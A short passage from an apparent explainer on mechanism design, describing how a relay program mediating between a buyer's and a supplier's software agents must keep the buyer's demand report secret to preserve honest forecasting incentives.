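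For two software agents, the mediator could be a simple relay program. The program would have to keep the buyer's original report secret. If the supplier's agent could read that report, it would know which "low" messages were really "high". It would then build only 5 units after a genuine "low", and the buyer's agent would go back to saying "high" whatever its forecast.
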